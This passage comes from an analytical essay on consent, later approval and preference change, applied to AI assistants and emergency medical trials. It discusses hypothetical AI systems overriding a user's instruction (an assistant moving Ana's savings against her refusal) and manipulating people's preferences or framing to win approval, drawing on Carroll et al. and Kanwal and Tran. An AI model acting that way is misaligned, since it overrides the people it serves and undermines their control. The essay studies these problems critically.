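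Factual errors are the easiest to correct because they are mistakes by the standard of the person's own goal. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is an unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens, so taking it to the park can't make it happy. Anyone can correct Alfred by showing him the wiring, just as anyone can open Fred's box to check what is inside.

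Even a factual error may not entitle a helper to set a decision aside. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, the assistant couldn't discount Ana's refusal as not really hers because she hasn't read about inflation, though it would still have good reason to tell her about it.

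Acting on a predicted change of values is harder to justify. Carlsmith describes Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. Denny knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would be expected to save several lives, and he would want to donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. His helper could describe them to him, but it would be outrageous for the helper to donate Denny's money based on that prediction. Denny isn't wrong about what the piano is or what the charity does, so we can't conclude from his present goals that he has made a mistake.

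A person's later approval of a change in their values doesn't show that the change was good, because almost any change of values can produce people who are pleased with it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him thinks today that it would brainwash him, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. A helper that predicts this change can also cause it by choosing the novel for him.

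The distinction is less sharp when a person already rejects one of their own desires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Excluding it goes beyond correcting a mistaken belief about the world, but it relies on a standard that Fred already holds. A prediction that Ana will stop caring about managing her own money has no such support, unless she already wishes she cared less.

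### Which idealised self?

Suppose the assistant nevertheless tries to work out what Ana would want if she knew everything relevant. Carlsmith objects that there may be no single answer, because people's values depend on the order in which things happen to them. He imagines meeting Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, and then moving to Delaware with her, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Similarly, Ana might want different things depending on whether she read a book about investing before or after one about living simply, even if she ended up knowing the same facts.

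The assistant could use Ana's present ideals to choose which route counts, but these may conflict as much as her other wishes. If it lets her idealised self choose instead, it must already know which idealised self to consult. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

A fully informed self might also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light reflecting off tiny machines and can't explain why. Carlsmith himself would prefer a world of happy puppies. The imagined version tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and he doesn't know whether to believe it.

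The best reply is that idealised selves don't have to agree about everything. Carlsmith points out that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so that would be a mistake whichever way he idealised himself. If the assistant considered a hundred plausible ways for Ana to learn about money and she favoured the transfer in ninety-five, it would have good evidence that she would come to favour the transfer. A reader of the essay added that people could idealise themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable, though the reader admitted that even the early steps involve value judgements.

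Agreement is also more likely on small matters than on large ones. The online post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* points out that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike from day to day, although each one's ideal world would be hell for the others. The post compares different people, but one person's possible selves may show the same pattern. Most of Ana's possible selves might agree about a savings account but disagree about what she should do with her life.

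Even complete agreement wouldn't give these selves authority over the actual person. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers, and would be inclined to listen if a wiser but still recognisable version of himself said "don't". He trusts them less as they become more alien. Yudkowsky also denies that his proposed system would have any moral authority, and says he wouldn't have to change his opinions to match its conclusions.

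Carlsmith writes about what people should value for themselves. A helper is in a weaker position, because an assistant that moves Ana's money on the advice of one of her possible selves has chosen for her which self to listen to, when she could make that choice herself.

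## What if the help itself produces the agreement?

Suppose the assistant moves Ana's money today and she approves in a year. She may approve because she has read about inflation and changed her mind by herself, as the assistant expected. Or she may approve because a year of receiving an extra £33 a month has changed how she feels about interest. In that case, the transfer helped produce the agreement the assistant was counting on.

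So "she would eventually agree" could be a forecast for a year in which the assistant moves the money or for one in which it doesn't. The forecast is the same either way for Ana, but not for two other savers who have also told the assistant to leave their money where it is. Cara would keep refusing for the rest of her life if the assistant did as she asked, but if it moved her money, she would get used to the interest and approve. Sam would agree after watching his savings lose value, but if the assistant moved his money without telling him, he would be so angry that he would never approve.

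| Saver | Agrees if helped now? | Agrees if left alone? | Forecast rule, using the helped path | Forecast rule, using the unhelped path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Moves her money | Moves her money |
| Cara | Yes | No | Moves her money | Leaves it alone |
| Sam | No | Yes | Leaves it alone | Moves his money |
| Ben | No | No | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

The forecast rule, under which the assistant helps now if the person would agree later, fails whether the forecast is based on the helped path or the unhelped path. The assistant moves Cara's money based on the helped path, and she agrees only because it did. A helper with enough influence could make almost any forecast of this kind come true. The assistant moves Sam's money based on the unhelped path, where he would have agreed, but the transfer ensures that he never will.

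The commenter's rule, under which the assistant waits for people who would agree and helps the others at once, does no better. If the assistant uses the helped path, it waits for Cara's agreement, which she won't give until she is helped, and it overrides Sam, who would have agreed within a year if it had waited. If it uses the unhelped path, it treats Sam well but overrides Cara because it predicts that she will never agree, even though the help itself leads her to agree.

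The consent rule avoids these problems because the assistant leaves the money alone until the saver says yes. Sam gets his interest in a year, and Cara never gets hers. However, the assistant can still influence their answers by how it talks to them.

### Brainwashing and bringing up children

The extreme case is brainwashing. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting, afterwards, to whatever he has done to them. If later consent always justified earlier acts, he would be justified in doing anything to them. Carter's 1974 thesis rules this out by making an exception for warped preferences. That seems right, but not every way of changing someone's preferences can count as warping them, since good teaching changes preferences too.

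Chwang first suggests treating brainwashing as a change of mind. The bystander refused before being brainwashed and agrees now, and the earlier opinion surely counts for more. But this doesn't help with children whose parents belong to a cult. The parents restrict the children and also teach them beliefs that will lead them to approve of the restrictions, so the children never had an earlier opinion that could count for more. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with the point that ordinary parents do much the same.

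Chwang therefore looks at how the agreement came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's own reasoning, whereas a man who is grabbed as he is about to step onto a broken bridge can still use his to decide whether he consents afterwards. Chwang points out that the same requirement applies to prior consent, since a surgeon who brainwashes a patient into agreeing today isn't allowed to operate tomorrow. He leaves it to consent theorists to work out exactly which routes to agreement are legitimate.

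Ordinary upbringing shows how hard that would be. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano, and at twenty she says they were right. She has thought about the hours she lost and what she can now play, so she reached her approval by her own reasoning. But she loves music partly because they made her practise, and she didn't reason her way into loving it. Much of upbringing works through habit in this way. If the influence of habit disqualified later approval, parents could hardly ever rely on it.

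The test may also be too lenient. Someone who grew up in a cult can reason carefully from what his parents taught him and conclude that they were right to keep him away from other children. Only his premises are wrong. It might help to also ask whether he has had a real chance to hear the other side and reject those premises. The pianist has friends who gave up their lessons and don't regret it, whereas the person raised in the cult may never have spoken to anyone outside it. This is a matter of degree, though, because most parents limit what a small child hears.

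Cara's approval comes through her own reasoning if she looks at the £400, thinks about her reasons for refusing and decides they were poor. That is much less clear if she approves only because the new account has come to seem normal.

### Being glad either way

A person's approval can be sincere, reasonable and free of manipulation, and still be poor evidence that the act was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues this about people deciding for themselves. One evening she was choosing between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she had it, yet it doesn't follow that she should have one now.

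Harman argues that the young mother's gladness isn't a mistake. The mother can recognise that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away. She has learned nothing new that counts in favour of having a baby at fourteen, but she now loves someone who didn't exist when she made the choice.

Harman uses this case to argue against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to the principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert on it. But whom you love changes over time, and this partly determines which preferences are reasonable for you.

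Her more contested example is about parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will come to love the person the child becomes, and both they and the child will probably be glad of the decision. Some deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their own deafness conclude that nobody should cure it in any baby. Harman thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable, since deafness has shaped who they are, but that this gladness doesn't support their conclusion, because deafness hasn't yet shaped the baby. Many deaf advocates would dispute her further view that the parents should choose the implant, but her objection to this reasoning doesn't depend on that view.

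In both cases, the people deciding would be glad whatever they chose. If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting. Harman thinks she can still choose wrongly, because waiting would be so much better for her.

Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Mary will be intensely glad if she has the child, because she will love it, but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because people feel less strongly about having been prudent.

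Harman still thinks expected gladness is often good evidence that a choice is right, though it doesn't make the choice right. She would be glad she had worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness would be evidence of a reason that already existed. Gladness is poor evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

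The same applies to helpers. Suppose Ana's assistant accepts a job for her in another city, although she told it not to. Five years later she has a partner and a daughter there, and she wouldn't undo the move. If she had stayed, she would probably have felt the same about the life she built at home. Her gladness is therefore very weak evidence that the assistant was right.

People don't become as attached to savings accounts as they do to their daughters, so Ana's approval of the transfer would be better evidence. But people form weaker attachments too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

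One possible remedy is to count later approval only if the person would have come to it on both paths, as Ana would. The philosopher Caspar Hare pressed Harman on a related idea, that nobody can justify an act by a fact that depends on doing it. She replies that this may not catch every mistake. There might be an act that a woman ought to do but would reasonably prefer not to have done, whether or not she did it. Her preference would mislead her even though it didn't depend on her choice. Harman leaves open whether such acts exist. If they do, even a judgement that is the same on both paths can be wrong.

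### Choices that change the chooser

Having a child is a standard example of a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches someone what it is like, which she couldn't have known without having it, and changes her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. This makes it hard for a helper to rely on either a person's refusal or her later approval, since she refuses without knowing what the experience is like and approves by standards it gave her.

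In Harman's example, she doesn't mind being a little lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. If she joined the Army Reserves, she would become tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. If someone else had enlisted her for her own good, the army would have caused both the change and her approval of it.

One way to evaluate a law is to ask whether it makes people better off in their own view. This test respects their judgement and uses what they know about their own lives. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy with their choice either way. They think some measure of welfare might settle the matter, although there are serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

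The problem also arises with much smaller interventions. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as automatic enrolment in a pension does. Some nudges help people get what they already clearly want or overcome a problem of self-control. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates these from cases where people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or where the nudge shapes what they later prefer. Cara is in the last position, because she is content with whatever her money currently earns, whether that is nothing or 4%. If the assistant asks her afterwards which account is better, her answer will mostly reflect which account it put her in.

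### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts over time. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function gives each step a score, and the AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Normally the reward function stays the same throughout. In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, it can change. The model has five parts:

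- S, the possible states of the world.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one, θ, includes whatever affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- R, which gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step.
- T, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action.

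Through T, the AI's actions can change the person's judgement. The same step can therefore get different scores depending on which version of her is judging, and a designer who wants a single total has to choose between them. For a sequence of H steps, the most obvious choices are:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Total to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | The person as she was at the start, θ₀ | Sum of R(step t; θ₀) |
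| Current preferences | The person as she is at that step, θₜ | Sum of R(step t; θₜ) |
| Final preferences | The person as she is at the end, θ_H | Sum of R(step t; θ_H) |

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives +10 to a step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to doing nothing and +100 to more theories. Starting with ordinary Bob, the totals over three steps are:

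| Policy | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Always show theories | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An AI that maximises initial preferences leaves Bob alone. One that maximises current preferences turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his objection at the first step. With only two steps, this second AI would leave him alone, since converting him totals −100 + 100 = 0, which is less than the 20 from leaving him alone. An AI that maximises final preferences converts him even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob rates that step +100.

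Scoring by final preferences resembles using the forecast rule on the helped path and has the same flaw. Carroll and colleagues also give a more everyday example, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the request would be horrified.

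Another problem with scoring by current preferences is that it adds ordinary Bob's −100 to the conspiracy theorist's +100 as though both used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare a person's different selves in this way. If no one can, the total of 100 doesn't show that Bob is better off.

Going by a person's initial preferences looks safest, but only if those preferences are good. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it keeps showing him theories. If he somehow recovers, it converts him back, because it still goes by what he wanted at the start. Asking him again from time to time may not help either, since he may say he wants more theories.

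An AI that follows someone's initial preferences may even have to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. He now rates each step −10 and would like to stop, but the AI keeps encouraging him to serve an ambition he no longer has.

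### Which objectives push and which hold back

Carroll and colleagues tell another story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. When she is tired she rates a nudge −100, and once she has energy she rates it +100. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, though others would call that paternalistic. No objective that uses only these numbers can treat Bob and Diana differently.

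The paper compares eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts as his ordinary self, Diana starts tired, and the AI plans at least three steps ahead unless its objective limits it to one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | The person at each step | Influences them | Leaves him alone |
| Final preferences | The person at the end | Influences them | Encourages him until the last step |
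| Initial preferences | The person at the start | Leaves them alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves them alone | Encourages him |
| Myopic | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves them alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
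| Privileged | Whichever version the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unanimity | Every version she could become | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

Five of these objectives reward influence in at least one of the stories, and a privileged one may too. The natural-shifts objective corresponds to the unhelped path. It gives the helper no credit for agreement like Cara's, but it loses the benefit of helping people judge better than they would have alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry.

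Planning only one step ahead prevents slow manipulation but not quick manipulation. A news feed that plans this way serves clickbait, because people click on it at once. One that plans further ahead accounts for the trust it would lose by serving clickbait. But planning further ahead also gives an AI time to benefit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the AI can permanently change a person's preferences from one set to another. Suppose the AI maximises how well it satisfies the preferences she has at each moment. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the AI will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. So an assistant that serves someone for years could have a reason to make her easier to please.

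The constrained objective has the opposite fault. If an AI may not alter how someone's preferences develop, it can't do the main job of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this constraint allows is doing nothing.

The paper's own proposal is a unanimity test called ParetoUD. A policy passes if every version of the person that could arise expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In symbols, EU(policy; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every version θ, where EU is the expected total score. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The AI may therefore influence Bob, but only if every version of him that could arise accepts the result.

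The drawback is that every version of a person has a veto. Tired Diana's veto stops the trainer from ever nudging her. Even versions that never exist have a veto if the AI could have produced them. Teaching ordinary Bob to check his sources would fail the test if the conspiracy theorist he might have become would hate the lesson. The test can also be stricter than the consent rule. If Ana objects today to a transfer ever happening, her veto would still block it after she had changed her mind and asked for it.

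Unanimity doesn't guarantee that the influence is good, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie thinks drinking two is better than one, so the influence passes the unanimity test. But the score Charlie gives his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he worries more and still misses his target. Each version takes its own level of anxiety for granted, so none objects to becoming more anxious.

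The example shows a limitation of the model that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A person can score what the AI does, but she can't directly score being changed from one version of herself into another. This matters here because Chwang's test concerns that change and whether it came about through her own reasoning.

### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the unanimity test, so an AI that followed the test would often do nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should limit how they do so. In their proposal, the AI tries to increase a person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that respect certain constraints.

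One constraint limits retrospective dissatisfaction. At the end of some period, the person looks back with the preferences she has by then. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would rather things had gone differently in some way that was readily available. The constraint is D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where D is her dissatisfaction, τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her preference state at the end, and ε is the maximum dissatisfaction allowed.

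By itself, this constraint would protect Sam, who would still be furious about the transfer. It wouldn't protect Bob, because as a conspiracy theorist he looks back with complete satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with four others:

- Bounded influence: the person's preferences may not move too far or too fast from how they would have developed under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI may not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences.
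- Inner coherence: the AI may not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

To illustrate bounded influence, suppose ordinary Bob counts as 0, the conspiracy theorist counts as 1, and the baseline is what happens if the AI does nothing. Three rounds of conspiracy theories leave Bob 1 away from the baseline after each round, for a total of 3. A limit of 2 on the total would rule this out. But Diana's numbers are the same, so that limit would also stop her trainer from nudging her three times in a row. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, and suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor. If the baseline for Diana were a human trainer, the AI could nudge her about as much as a human would. Someone still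 has to decide which baseline is fair. Kanwal and Tran admit that doing nothing is a bad baseline for a person whose preferences already reflect an addiction.

Epistemic integrity separates the two cases better. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to exercise doesn't have to mislead Diana. Kanwal and Tran can make this distinction because they model beliefs separately from preferences, while Carroll and colleagues combine them in θ. However, the constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement, so parents in a cult would satisfy it if they taught their children nothing factually false.

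Kanwal and Tran present the constraints as a starting point and leave open how to measure each quantity and how strict each limit should be. None of the constraints requires permission. The assistant could move Ana's money against her instruction and still leave her satisfied, no worse informed and hardly changed.

### A kind helper with too much power

Even if the assistant asks Ana before doing anything with her money, the question can shape her answer. The online post *Consent across power differentials* asks how someone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a lot of control. Its example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. The babysitter can let the child choose, but has already influenced the choice by setting up the situation. The post concludes that a powerful helper can manipulate any sign of a person's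 wishes, even without meaning to.

Suppose the assistant knows Ana just as well. If it writes "Your savings are losing value, and you could earn £400 a year", she will say yes. If it writes "You could move your savings to an account whose rate may fall", she will say no. Both messages are true. If it sends nothing, the money stays where it is. The assistant therefore in effect chooses the outcome, even if Ana makes the decision herself.

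This can work even on people who aren't especially gullible. Kanwal and Tran cite the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because the person in it already knows what the act is worth to her, and the robot's question doesn't change her view.

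Good intentions don't solve the problem. Laws and customs about consent mostly guard against people who want something for themselves, such as advertisers or colonisers. The post is about a helper who acts out of love or a strong sense of morality, but who is stronger, faster, cleverer or better informed than the person being helped, or has more allies. Such a helper can't choose not to influence the person, because silence influences her too.

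One partial remedy is to stop the assistant from choosing its words based on the answer they will get. Kanwal and Tran treat how an AI presents information and frames options as separate from its actions, and as something designers and institutions can control. For example, a regulator could write a standard message about low-interest accounts that states both the £400 and the risk that the rate will fall. The assistant might still be able to predict Ana's reply, but it couldn't choose the wording to get a particular one. It could still choose when to ask her, such as just after she had opened an alarming gas bill.

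The post puts more weight on what happens after the first answer. The person needs the chance to change her mind, to notice what she couldn't have foreseen and to have the helper put things right. The post suggests that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, though its author doubts that anyone can remove the difference completely. Ana is better off than the child in this respect, because she can ask her sister about savings accounts or read about them somewhere the assistant doesn't control. She loses much of that protection if the assistant also chooses what she reads and summarises her sister's messages.

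## What does it cost to wait for consent in an emergency?

A day's delay costs Ana a little over £1. For someone bleeding heavily after a car crash, an hour's delay can be fatal, and she may be unconscious and unable to consent. Doctors can treat her anyway because she would presumably agree. Putting her into an experiment is harder to justify, but without experiments on patients like her, doctors can't find out which emergency treatments work. Some researchers who run these experiments have measured how long it takes to ask first.

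### How deferred consent works

Suppose this woman arrives at a hospital where doctors are testing a drug against a placebo. Under deferred consent, they check that she meets the trial's criteria, randomly assign her to the drug or the placebo, and give it to her immediately. As soon as they reasonably can afterwards, they ask a relative or other legal representative for consent. If she recovers enough to decide, they ask her too. Such patients can rarely be asked beforehand. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) cites a UK intensive care trial in which only 2.6% of patients could give informed consent before they entered it.

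Consent sought after the first treatment comes too late to affect it. Guidance from the University of Liverpool on children's trials calls "deferred consent" a misnomer for this reason. Researchers are asking to use data they have already collected and to keep the child in the trial. A mother may agree to both requests and still mind that nobody asked her first, so her yes isn't quite subsequent consent in Chwang's sense.

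Sometimes waiting for consent would harm the research more than the patient. In *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (2026), doctors scanned the brains of critically ill patients, many of them after a cardiac arrest, an assault or a car crash. They didn't ask relatives for consent first, even when they were in the room, because the scans had to be done immediately to be useful for the study.

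### What the law allows

The US rule, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, dates from 1996. The EU rule is Article 35 of the Clinical Trials Regulation, *Clinical trials in emergency situations*. The UK added an exception for adults in 2006, in *Amendment of the Clinical Trials Regulations*. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, in force since April 2026, changed the exception's wording only slightly. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England, provides guidance on what UK researchers should do afterwards.

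| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Life-threatening, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Sudden and life-threatening, or otherwise serious | Both the treatment and the trial procedure are urgent |
| Risk and benefit | Possible direct benefit, with risks that are reasonable for the condition | Possible direct benefit, with minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment | An ethics committee approves the procedure |
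| Before treatment | Consult the local community, and try to reach a representative or give a relative the chance to object | Confirm that the researcher knows of no earlier objection by the patient | Confirm that getting a representative's consent isn't reasonably practicable |
| Afterwards | Tell the patient or family, who can end participation at any time | Ask for consent to continue | Ask a representative for consent, and usually the patient too once she is able |
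| If the answer is no | She leaves without penalty | She leaves and can object to the use of her data | Researchers follow a plan for withdrawals made in advance |

The US rule comes closest to an opt-out, since the patient stays in the trial unless somebody objects. In the EU and the UK, researchers have to ask for consent afterward. All three exceptions apply only to patients who can't decide for themselves at the time.

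### The 1.2 hours

The delay figure comes from CRASH, an international trial of steroids for head injury. Some hospitals' ethics committees required a relative's consent before a patient could join, while others let the doctor in charge decide. *Research in emergency situations* (CRASH Trial Management Group, 2004) reports that hospitals that waived consent randomised patients 1.2 hours sooner after injury (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.8 hours) and recruited more patients. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to these policies, so part of the gap may have other causes, such as faster ambulances.

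Shakur, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, report that researchers had to withdraw only one of the 10,008 patients in CRASH, at a relative's request. This is weak evidence that the others agreed, because the figure could be the same if a third of the families had disliked what happened and kept quiet. Where hospitals had waived consent, doctors told patients and relatives about the trial without asking them to agree. Anyone who said nothing stayed in, much as Ana's money would stay in whichever account the assistant had put it. Some patients had died or were too badly injured to object, and the rest had already had at least some of the treatment, so there was less left to refuse. At the other hospitals, relatives had agreed in advance.

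Requiring consent first can also prevent a trial from happening. From 2004 to 2006, UK law required a representative's consent before an unconscious patient could join a drug trial. According to Shakur and colleagues, a trial of a clot-dissolving drug for cardiac arrest was one of several that foundered because of the new laws.

### The "consent rituals" letter

A delay of 1.2 hours matters only if the treatment works less well later. Tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, is one such treatment. CRASH-2, a second trial by the same group, tested it on 20,211 injured patients in 40 countries. According to *Tranexamic acid and trauma-induced coagulopathy*, 14.5% of those who got the drug died, against 16.0% of those who got the placebo, or about one fewer death for every 67 patients treated. *Tranexamic acid in pediatric trauma* reports that the drug helped most within three hours of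 the injury. Given later, it may have increased deaths from bleeding.

In *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research*, a 2011 letter to *The Lancet*, Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues combined the two findings. If asking a relative takes over an hour, a patient who could have received the drug two and a quarter hours after her injury gets it after almost three and a half hours, when it may no longer help. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011), Roberts and colleagues concluded that about one sixth of the patients in CRASH-2 missed the chance to benefit.

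Far fewer than one sixth of the patients died for lack of the drug. A sixth of 20,211 is about 3,400 people, and half of them would have been given the placebo anyway. If the other 1,700 got the drug too late to help, and it would otherwise have saved one in 67 of them, about 25 people died because of the delay. This estimate is rough. The true figure could be higher, because the one in 67 is an average that includes people treated late, or lower, because the letter applied a delay measured in a head-injury trial to patients in a different trial.

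Delay can also hide a drug's effect from researchers. Suppose one in six patients gets the drug too late to benefit, and it lowers deaths by 1.8 percentage points among the rest. The average drop is then only 1.5 points, and a trial needs about 44% more patients to detect it as reliably as a 1.8-point drop. If researchers miss the effect, patients outside the trial lose the drug's benefit too.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that when consent procedures could reduce or obscure a treatment's effect in this way, "seeking consent is actually unethical". They applied this to patients who are conscious and have relatives with them, arguing that the urgency rules out fully informed consent. That goes well beyond the three legal exceptions. It also goes beyond the evidence, because CRASH measured the delay caused by getting consent from relatives. A doctor can tell a conscious patient about a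 trial in two sentences and leave her out if she says no, even if her agreement wouldn't count as informed consent.

### Was the cost visible only in hindsight?

In one of several replies printed in *The Lancet* in July 2011, Epstein and Wilson (2011) agreed that consent in an emergency is largely a ritual that fails to respect the patient's autonomy. But they feared that drug companies would exploit the change if consent were no longer required, and thought the research industry should first show that it could be trusted. Roberts and colleagues replied that protecting patients from bad trials is a job for ethics committees, not for seriously ill patients or their distressed relatives.

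Zutlevics, who chaired a hospital research ethics committee in Australia, objected that the argument relied on hindsight. The delay looks lethal because tranexamic acid turned out to work. If it had been useless or harmful, waiting would have done the patients no harm, or even protected them. Roberts and colleagues answered that delay can hide a drug's harms as well as its benefits, and pointed to their first trial, which showed that steroids increased deaths after head injury.

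This is a good answer about what researchers can learn, but it doesn't help the argument about what patients lose. The drug tested in CRASH made death more likely, so time spent looking for a relative delayed a harmful treatment. The 1.2 hours therefore come from a trial in which waiting probably did patients no harm and may have protected some of them.

Before a trial, nobody knows whether it will turn out like CRASH or like CRASH-2. If doctors think a drug is as likely to cause 15 extra deaths per 1,000 patients as to prevent 15, a patient loses nothing on average by getting it late. Delay harms her on average only to the extent that existing evidence favours the drug. There is usually some such evidence, and US researchers have to show it before they can use the exception, but the expected loss before the trial is smaller than the loss calculated after the drug has been shown to work.

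### Consent to treatment and consent to an experiment

Boylan and colleagues claimed that the letter argued for lower ethical standards in research than in ordinary practice. Roberts and colleagues thought research was held to higher standards. Doctors could give an untested drug to every patient as ordinary treatment, but faced special consent procedures if they gave it to half of them to find out whether it worked. They had given steroids for head injuries for more than 30 years outside controlled trials, and the practice turned out to be dangerous.

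A doctor who gives an unconscious woman steroids because he thinks they will help her can reasonably assume that she would want them. In a trial, however, chance picks her treatment, partly for the sake of future patients, and it is less obvious that she would agree to that. The best reply is that if doctors don't know which option is better, choosing at random doesn't make her worse off on average. But some people object to being part of an experiment even when it does them no harm, and doctors can't tell whether an unconscious stranger is one of them.

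People who approve of deferred consent don't always have this difference in mind. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that many patients assumed the trial doctors had simply chosen the best treatment for them. One said that "whatever the doctors have done, they've done for my benefit". Support fell considerably once people understood that chance would decide which treatment they received.

### What patients and families say

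Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of attitudes to deferred consent among adults. Most people accepted it, but the share who did ranged from 50% to 95.6% even in the favourable studies. Acceptance was generally higher for low-risk trials. The table compares some of these studies with two other surveys.

| Trial | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar targets in intensive care | 210 patients | 95.6% accepted it |
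| A study of microbes in intensive care patients | 135 patients | 73% accepted it |
| Plasma given before reaching hospital | 93 patients and representatives | 88.2% agreed with their own enrolment |
| Surgical removal of clots after a stroke | About 30 patients and representatives | 78% opposed it |
| Heart-lung machine for cardiac arrest | 32 survivors and relatives | 81.3% accepted it |
| Imagined trial of two common fluids for children with sepsis | 66 parents | 68% would accept it |

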